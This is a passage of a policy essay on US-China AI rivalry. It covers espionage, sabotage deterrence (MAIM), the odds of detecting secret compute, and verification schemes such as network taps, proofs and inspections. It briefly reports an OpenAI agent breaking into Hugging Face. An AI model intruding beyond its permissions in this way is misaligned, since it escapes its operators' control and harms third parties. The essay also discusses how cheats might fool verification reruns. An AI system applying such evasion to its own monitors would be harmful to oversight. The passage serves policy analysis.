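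Data from past thefts could help Chinese agencies choose their targets. Lohn mentions the theft of records on American government personnel and of financial data on about half of all Americans. The Salt Typhoon intrusions into phone networks may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Such data could show which engineers have debts or whom they call, but not whether a company has exceeded a compute cap.

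The clearest AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who began copying confidential files in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them in its data centres. Within weeks a Beijing company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, according to The Cipher Brief, and he later founded his own AI company in China. Google noticed unauthorised uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

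Ding seems to have been building a business more than working for a spy agency. Still, if one employee could take such files for more than a year, a professional service could probably do at least as well. Beijing would have learned a lot from his files about how Google builds its clusters, but much less about what Google was training on them.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) considered it likely that China and other powers had already penetrated American AI laboratories. They also warned that attackers could steal or watch closely guarded models, even at the most advanced sites under construction, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Many passages in the public version of the report are blacked out, so readers can't check much of the evidence, and vulnerabilities alone don't show that spies have got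 in.

Lohn argues that Chinese access may improve because companies are writing down more of their expertise for AI agents to use. This puts knowledge that once existed only in engineers' heads into files that hackers can copy.

Chinese firms also track American forces without stealing data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they use AI to analyse flight trackers, shipping data and satellite images. According to Asia Times, one of these firms, MizarVision, publishes its results on social media and buys its images from suppliers outside the United States. Washington therefore can't stop it by restricting American satellite companies. This tracking can show where an aircraft carrier is, but not whether its commanders use AI to choose targets.

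### Does spying tell Beijing more than the press?

Spying could probably reveal violations of two of the sample pledges. A Chinese agency with access to a laboratory's usage logs could learn within days that AI systems had taken over more research than the pledge allowed, or that a training run had passed the cap. The press might take months to report either violation, and the logs would be much harder to dispute than an anonymous quotation. Spies might also learn of an incident in less than the 97 days it took for the Medicare breach to become public.

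*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether companies could automate AI research in secret, lists the objection that Chinese intelligence would probably discover such a project. If so, critics have a stronger case for American exposure than the one they usually make, because it would hold even if no employee spoke to a reporter. Arnold also thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have lax security and the Chinese state can watch its own people with few legal restrictions. He does count China's open-weight models as an advantage for American agencies.

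But visibility that depends on bad security may not last. Lohn wants the government to require AI developers to protect their systems better, and if the developers succeed, Beijing will lose some of its ability to check on them. The United States has a good reason to require better security, since an intruder who can verify a pledge can often steal the model too.

Access to a company's network would also reveal little about secret military programmes. Anthropic says it can't see how the Pentagon uses its models once they are deployed, so a spy inside Anthropic couldn't either. To check the pledge on nuclear decisions, Beijing would have to penetrate some of the best-protected systems in the United States.

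### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want governments to use intelligence to stop each other's AI projects, without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this plan, if one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Every country would expect this, so none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already approaching this situation.

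Arnold objects that a country can't deter what it can't see. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a better algorithm could matter more and wouldn't show up in satellite photographs. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to respond, and work spread across many laboratories would be hard for any intelligence service to monitor. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because the target can't tell whether an intruder is checking on its progress or stealing its secrets.

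Mistakes would be dangerous in both directions. Arnold imagines American agencies seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking it for a dash to superintelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making such a dash in a given year, and the agencies would detect it 80% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. By the earlier formula for false alarms, only about 30% of their alarms would be real, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

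Hendrycks has suggested a clearer trigger: thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. He said this would probably take months and that rivals would be able to see it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, questions this. It argues that the automation of research increases gradually, so a government could approach the threshold in small steps without ever clearly crossing it, and that the last stage might be too fast to stop.

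*Superintelligence Strategy* also says that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without the inspections. MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. This partly answers Arnold, since agencies would no longer have to judge how capable a hidden model was, but it would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

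A treaty requires less of intelligence services than MAIM does. It can tolerate more false alarms, because a government that sees something suspicious can ask for an explanation or an inspection before it does anything drastic. But Arnold's point about algorithms still applies, since a country could obey a compute cap while building a system far more capable than the negotiators expected.

### The odds of finding a secret project

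In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China, under a deal, locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The group estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. It gave that range an 80% probability, assuming that both the diversion and the American search are competent. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*.

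Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says this means the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5% of China's chips. That doesn't follow if the percentage refers to the world's compute. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 14% of the world total, so 1.4% of the world's compute would be a tenth of China's, and the United States would have found only 90%.

Applied to today's world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, the range means China could hide between 20,000 and 280,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days, and 280,000 would complete almost nine times as many in 90 days. China could therefore easily break a low cap with hidden chips, even though they would be a tiny share of the world's compute.

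The range may also be too optimistic. Epoch AI's low estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 290,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the top of that range. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily well hidden, and under a deal both governments would have far more power to trace them. But the estimate depends heavily on that search going well. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

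The group argues that the hidden chips would do China little good. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that they would take more than a decade to produce AI that gave China a decisive advantage. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project both stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10%. That figure combines two chances, so it doesn't show how likely detection is. A project with a 90% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of advancing fast enough would have a 9% chance of success, as would a project with a 30% chance of each. In the first case, American intelligence would miss the project 90% of the time, and the United States would be protected mainly by China's shortage of chips.

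One reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down. But China would also get that benefit by complying. Cheating would put the benefit at risk, since discovery could end the deal and free the Americans to race ahead.

A stronger objection is that the deal may not last long enough. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group itself gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A secret project that would need more than a decade to win under the deal could still give its owner a head start if the deal collapsed after five years.

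The estimate also counts only unambiguous evidence, and real intelligence is often less clear. In February 2026, more than five years after the alleged event, American officials accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The international monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of one in satellite images. American agencies may have better evidence, but making it public could expose how they got it. The two governments also still have no agreed definition of a nuclear test that they could use to settle the dispute.

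## The Chinese argument that the United States is the opaque side

Chinese officials and scholars make almost the opposite complaint about openness. They say that American companies keep their best models closed while Chinese companies publish theirs, and that American military AI is secret. Many also suspect that Americans who call for safety rules or a slowdown really want to hold China back. Officials say much less than scholars about whether anyone could verify an American pledge.

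### The reaction to Amodei's slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging leading AI laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed. Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted Washington to further restrict China's access to chips, chip-making equipment and foreign data centres.

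In a short official response, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, went further in an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Such an editorial shows what the party is happy for people to read, but it isn't a negotiating position.

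Amodei's words partly support the charge. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". But he also asked American companies to slow down, which someone who only wanted to contain China would have no reason to do. Donald Trump rejected that half of the proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

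Some Chinese experts saw no real disagreement between the two men. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that they thought Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. If calling for a slowdown and opposing one are both evidence of containment, nothing Americans say about a slowdown could count against the theory. Political scientists who think open debate reveals a democracy's intentions assume that foreigners take the debate at face value, and these experts did not.

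Despite the rejection of Amodei's plan, senior Chinese figures have acknowledged the danger. Xue Lan, head of the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement, which is close to the sample pledge on AI research. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar warnings, including Xi Jinping's call in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI wants an international agreement and selected encouraging statements, but Xi's words matter far more in China than a newspaper editorial does.

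### What China's intelligence chief objects to

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September. He listed six risks: threats to political security, cyberattacks, spying and leaks, technological monopoly, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare.

Chen's fourth risk comes closest to an argument about openness. In the Chinese text, he accuses certain countries of using "national security" to justify trade blacklists, technical controls and closed-source ecosystems that keep others from advanced technology. On warfare, he cites the use of AI to identify targets and support decisions in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He also names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in hacking. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber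 threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China and did not discuss China's own cyber operations.

Chen's complaint is that closed models deny technology to other countries, not that they could hide a broken promise. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him supporting "the open sharing of achievements". But he warns that foreign spies are collecting Chinese data and that Chinese users are leaking it by typing it into foreign AI products. He wants other countries to share their technology while China guards its information more closely.

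At a briefing on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning commission, urged countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities and to build trust in each other's AI systems, according to Phoenix (2026). Wang also said Chinese developers should disclose risks and incidents themselves. The reported remarks don't include a way for one government to verify another's disclosures.

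### The scholars' case

Five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai make a more detailed argument about American secrecy in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a response to Anthropic's June proposal for a verifiable pause. They write that companies could announce a slowdown and continue improving their models internally. They also cite the Pentagon's announcement in May that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would deploy AI on its classified networks. From this they conclude that leading AI research is "increasingly entering classified, opaque environments".

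The agreements don't quite show that. They cover the use of AI on military networks, and a company can supply a finished model while doing its research in ordinary data centres. Classified use could hide a breach of the pledge on nuclear decisions, but it is weak evidence of where companies train their models.

A Commerce Department order is better evidence for the Fudan researchers' argument. On 12 June the department told Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer. Chinese officials already could not download the leading American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict the use of their services in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The June order showed that the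 US government could block other foreigners' access as well.

The Fudan researchers also question Anthropic's motives. The company filed draft papers for a share sale on 1 June, proposed an industry-wide pause on 4 June and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A reputation for safety could raise its share price, and a pause could protect its lead. These incentives are a fair reason for suspicion, but they don't show that the company's warning is false.

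Chinese scholars' emphasis depends partly on where they are speaking. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. Ten days earlier, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) had criticised both governments. She wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding its sanctions, and that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks. She also saw a practical benefit in open models. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

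### Why a weaker country might need secrecy

Chinese arms control scholars have long argued that transparency favours the stronger power. Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua, explained in *China and Nuclear Transparency* (2003) that China kept the size of its nuclear force ambiguous because it had few missiles that could reach the United States, and an enemy that knew how many there were might hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack.

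Wu Riqiang developed the idea in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), arguing that China's weapons deterred an attack because the attacker could not be sure of destroying them all. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), he modelled Soviet and American surprise attacks and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured.

A simple formula shows why even an honest count could be dangerous. Suppose an attacker has located n missiles and has a chance k of destroying each one. It also thinks there is a chance u that China has at least one more, which would survive. If the attacks on different missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that something survives to retaliate is

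1 − (1 − u)kⁿ

If n is 20, k is 99% and u is 30% (all invented figures), the attacker faces a 43% risk of retaliation. If China then truthfully declares that it has 20 missiles, and the attacker believes it, u falls to zero and the risk drops to 18%. The declaration makes China less safe even though it doesn't reveal where any missile is. The United States has thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, so it can publish a total at very little risk.

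Chinese diplomats also argue that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and they cite China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But outsiders can't verify intentions, and the argument from weakness becomes less convincing as China's arsenal grows. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found large fields of new Chinese missile silos, and in 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads.

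AI could also make secrecy less reliable. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University warns that AI could help the stronger country find the weaker one's nuclear forces. The weaker country might then feel pressure to fire its weapons before losing them.

Even so, Qi Haotian favours "limited two-way transparency". He suggests the two countries might eventually share some testing methods and safety information. During an incident, they would exchange only a few facts, such as when it happened, which sector it affected and whether someone might have faked it. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua doubts the two countries can soon achieve much mutual transparency about nuclear weapons, and calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

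### Hidden chips and published models

The nuclear argument applies fairly well to China's chips. A full list of Chinese data centres would help Washington find suppliers to sanction and, if the two countries ever resorted to sabotage, choose targets. China has about a seventh of America's compute, so losing any one site would hurt it more. China therefore has a reason to hide its chips even if it is obeying a compute cap.

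But hidden chips don't protect a country the way hidden missiles can, by deterring an attack. An American laboratory that fears a hidden data centre may decide to work faster, just as the imagined missile gap sped up American missile building.

The nuclear argument is reversed for model weights. A missile's location is useful to an enemy because it helps the enemy destroy the missile, but a model's weights are valuable in themselves, and a rival can copy them. Publishing them therefore helps whoever is behind. A Chinese company that trails the Americans can give away its model to win users without giving the leaders much they lack, while an American leader would be giving its advantage to competitors. The difference in openness may have more to do with who is ahead than with either country's political system, and a Chinese company that took the lead might stop publishing.

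China's willingness to negotiate may also depend on how strong it feels. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Beijing has long resisted bilateral talks in fields where it thinks it is behind, and has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition of discussing AI. A Chinese government adviser said Beijing might no longer need that condition, because Chinese laboratories had released so many impressive models since April.

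### Testing the Chinese argument

Published weights reveal a company's product but nothing about the work of the army or the security ministry. Some large Chinese developers also keep their best models closed. Phoenix reports that Chinese open models took 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. Those figures measure the models' popularity rather than how much China discloses. It is also unfair to compare Chinese companies' published products with the American military's secrets, since the Chinese military keeps secrets too.

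The Chinese critics rely heavily on American openness for their evidence. All 24 references in the Fudan paper are to Western sources, mostly American companies and news outlets. The researchers knew about the classified-network agreements because the Pentagon had announced them, and they learned from the Financial Times that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the NSA with offensive cyber operations. Chinese officials face no free press at home, so an American scholar would struggle to write a comparable paper about China's Ministry of State Security. Chinese secrets do sometimes leak, but in the case Martin mentions, a foreign news outlet reported the leaked documents, which appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries.

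### What Beijing can't tell

Despite these weaknesses, the Chinese critics are right that Beijing may be unable to tell whether the United States is keeping a pledge or hiding a breach.

Observers in Beijing could not tell from new model releases whether Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed down in September. 第一财经's *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026) pointed out that both companies released models on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) had already accused them of accelerating "on every front that matters". But a new release doesn't show that a company is still training models. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4 private for seven months after training it. Anthropic and OpenAI could have had finished models to sell on 22 September whether they slowed down on 12 September or carried on as before.

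Classified programmes make the problem harder. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States will break a compute cap within a year, and that a company and a classified programme are equally likely to be responsible. It expects to learn of 80% of breaches by companies but only 10% of classified ones, or 45% of breaches overall. After a year without a reported breach, Beijing would still see a 12% chance that one had occurred, and classified programmes would account for 82% of that chance. Even if reporters and leakers exposed every breach by a company, the chance of a hidden breach after such a year would still be 10%.

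The 10% detection rate may be too low for a compute cap, since satellites can see large data centres. That rate is more plausible for the pledge on nuclear decisions, where Beijing would have to rely on spies or American assurances. Beijing might not believe the assurances, just as Soviet scientists assumed that Nixon's public renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. More reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic would not reduce that doubt, because the evidence is in programmes that only the American government can open.

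## Agreed inspections as a remedy for unequal openness

Washington and Beijing could agree to inspect each other's AI development rather than rely on each other's press. On this view, unequal openness is a reason to negotiate verification, not to refuse a deal. The American vice president, JD Vance, has said he doesn't know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the "assurance dilemma". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that Beijing has the same problem, since it would have good reason to break an agreement if it believed American laboratories were secretly advancing.

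Identical inspections in both countries would narrow the transparency gap between them. In the earlier illustration, outsiders have a 90% chance of detecting an American breach within a year and a 30% chance of detecting a Chinese one. If inspectors caught 80% of the breaches that outsiders miss, the chance of detection would rise to 98% for the United States and 86% for China. The gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 12, because inspections add most where outsiders detect least. The 80% figure is invented, and much of the research on verification is about whether inspectors could come close to it.

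### Three approaches to checking

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises international dialogues on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, including Americans, Britons and Chinese. They start by turning broad goals into specific claims that someone could check. One such claim, from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is that the model running on certain chips is the same one that passed certain tests. Shih and colleagues then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary but not equally mature.

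Under agreed inspections, a developer opens its offices, logs and staff to human inspectors, who report to a regulator or an international body. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the American nuclear regulator, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. If each government appointed its own inspectors, Washington would still have to trust officials who answer to the Chinese Communist Party. *Local detours on a narrow path* concedes that truly independent regulators are unrealistic in China, but notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites there alongside Chinese agencies. International inspectors report to other governments, so they don't need a free press or independent courts in the country they visit. This precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon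 state, offers only some civilian sites for inspection and keeps its weapons programme closed.

Proof-based verification lets a developer reveal the answer to one question and keep everything else private. Lawfare describes how one party can run agreed code on its own data and prove to another that the code, the data and the result are genuine, without handing over the data. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) reports that Anthropic released such a system, FlashProve, in November 2026. A company that serves a model can attach a cryptographic proof to an answer, and a customer without access to the weights can use it to check that the company didn't substitute another model. At Tsinghua University, Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for independent checks that keep the weights private.

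A proof is just as valid mathematically in a country without free courts, but it covers only what the developer submits. FlashProve can show which model gave an answer, but not how much compute went into training it or whether the company has a stronger one elsewhere.

Infrastructure-based verification puts measuring equipment in the data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes network taps, which record the data passing between chips. The operator commits to the records in advance so that it can't change them later. Inspectors then select some at random, and each government reruns the work on computers it trusts, inside sealed rooms with no outside connection. The other government learns whether the results match what the operator declared, and the weights stay secret. This method doesn't depend on newspapers or courts, but both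 governments have to believe that nobody has tampered with the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to reduce that problem by recording a cluster's traffic without any processor that both sides have to trust.

### A training cap, from declaration to dispute

Suppose the two countries cap training at 10²⁶ operations, and a Chinese company declares a site with 50,000 chips. At the speed used in earlier examples, the site could complete about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days, enough to break the cap. The company reports that it used half this capacity for a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the other half to answer customers' queries. The United States can't simply trust this report, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

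Inspectors would first count the chips and make sure the taps covered all of them. They would then pick records at random and have the work rerun. To exceed the cap, the company must have put at least another 2 × 10²⁵ operations into training, about 13% of everything the site did, and disguised them as customer queries. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they pick at least one false record is

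1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 13% of the records are false, checking 35 at random gives about a 99% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors would therefore need to see very little of the company's work, which eases the trade-off between proof and secrecy. The calculation assumes that rerunning a false record always exposes it, but a clever cheat would write code designed to pass the test. Inspectors would also have to add up training at the company's other sites, in case it had split the run between them.

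A mismatched record might have an innocent cause, such as a faulty tap or small differences in how chips round numbers. A joint commission could ask the company for an explanation, then a second test, then a visit. A refusal would not prove guilt, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors showed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, suggests that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so nobody would have to guess the motive.

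After that, no court could force either country to comply. The injured government would have to choose between retaliating, leaving the agreement and putting up with the breach. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but doesn't specify what response would deter cheating, so Fred Iklé's 1961 question is still open.

### Six layers of verification

Network taps are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. They designed the layers to be largely independent, so that a cheat who defeated one would still face the others.

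| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips log traces of their own work | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared uses add up to the site's total | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for analysis |
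| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report breaches confidentially | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Search for breaches without consent | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The taps and sensors have an advantage over new chip features because engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies matter most for finding undeclared data centres.

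Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but they don't claim the system is ready. Cheats could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, though it's unclear how well they would work.

Estimates of how long the technical work would take depend on the task. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that regulators could introduce some checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips in about a year, and that these could later help monitor an international agreement.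 The checks would cover only part of the monitoring a training cap requires.

### A draft treaty that keeps the spies

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, is much stricter than the example above. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, including any new run the size of DeepSeek-V3's (3.3 × 10²⁴), and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days but take about five years to reach the ban threshold.

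The draft protects national technical means from interference and supports independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, so neither government would have to depend on inspectors alone. Intelligence agencies, supply records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspicious sites) would all help to locate chips. This suits two governments that distrust each other, because neither has to accept an international body's word that the other is complying.

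MIRI believes that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. It also says that the political will doesn't yet exist and that the agreement would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

### Whistleblowers, hidden sites and reluctant companies

Whistleblower programmes could bring back the inequality that inspections are supposed to reduce. In the earlier example of a secret known to a thousand people, fear of prison cut the chance of a leak within a year from 63% to about 10%. The chance may be closer to 10% among Chinese engineers who work under close state surveillance.

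Scher suggests stronger incentives for whistleblowers. The American securities regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and governments could offer asylum to a whistleblower's whole family. These offers might persuade an engineer who was already abroad, but one in Inner Mongolia would first have to leave China. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but a Chinese engineer is unlikely to speak freely with a Chinese official in the room. American negotiators would therefore have good reason to rely more on hardware and intelligence.

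Undeclared sites are a more serious difficulty, because even perfect checks on a declared data centre reveal nothing about a hidden one. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can find a site with about 10,000 H100s, but acknowledges that this figure rests on a single analysis and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. Challenge inspections could help to follow up a suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any site, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

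A limit on AI research would be even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test its own. For declared laboratories, Scher proposes resident auditors and AI tools that search code for forbidden research.

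American companies and officials may resist inspectors as strongly as their Chinese counterparts do. In 1987 American negotiators backed away from "anywhere, anytime" inspections once the Soviets began to accept them. The 1998 U.S. law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention forbids refusals. AI developers have trade secrets worth billions of dollars, and *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal and commercial obstacles may stop verification before technical ones do.

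Some Americans also support checks. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit outside evaluators. But companies willing to admit evaluators they know may still object to inspectors chosen by Beijing.

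### What inspectors could count

If network taps work as intended, inspectors could verify a training cap despite Dodge and Hochberg's objection that nobody can meaningfully inspect AI, which would make agreed inspections pointless. The cap limits the number of operations that go into a model, whatever the model does afterwards, and the taps would record the chips' work as well as their presence. Counting chips would not reveal a change of use.

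The case against inspections is much stronger for military systems. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles. Neither government is likely to let a rival attach recording equipment to its nuclear command network, so the pledge on human control would remain almost impossible to verify. Incident notification is more promising, since inspectors with access to a laboratory's logs could compare them with what its government had reported. The two governments would first have to agree on which incidents must be reported.

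### A pact without trust

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims only to make cheating detectable enough, and the penalty for it large enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice. Under Iklé's inequality, a higher chance of detection lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. If inspections raised the chance of catching a Chinese breach from 30% to 86%, as in the opening example, the penalty needed would fall from more than 2.3 times the gain from cheating to about a sixth of it. A government might be willing to impose the smaller penalty.

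Wagman would also limit the agreement to what neither government wants, which is to lose control of a system that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. Washington and Beijing disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the research that AI systems do on their own or an unusual increase in chip use. If those signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Inspectors could measure chip use with taps and meters, but they would need a laboratory's internal logs to measure its automated research. A government that was ahead would also be tempted to argue that the threshold for slowing down had not been reached.

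Wagman has worked in a field where rival governments already accept some scrutiny. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its assessors visit member countries and publish reports, including ones on the United States in 2016 and China in 2019. But they examine whether a country's laws and agencies work, which is much easier than finding a secret programme that the state itself is running.

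An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now, and recommends that the two countries improve AI safety separately but in parallel. The Institute for Progress wants the American government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures in the meantime. Otherwise, a government that decided it wanted a cap would have to wait for engineers to build, test and install the verification equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects and trying to defeat the proposed systems. Either country could start both in its own data centres before the other agreed to anything.
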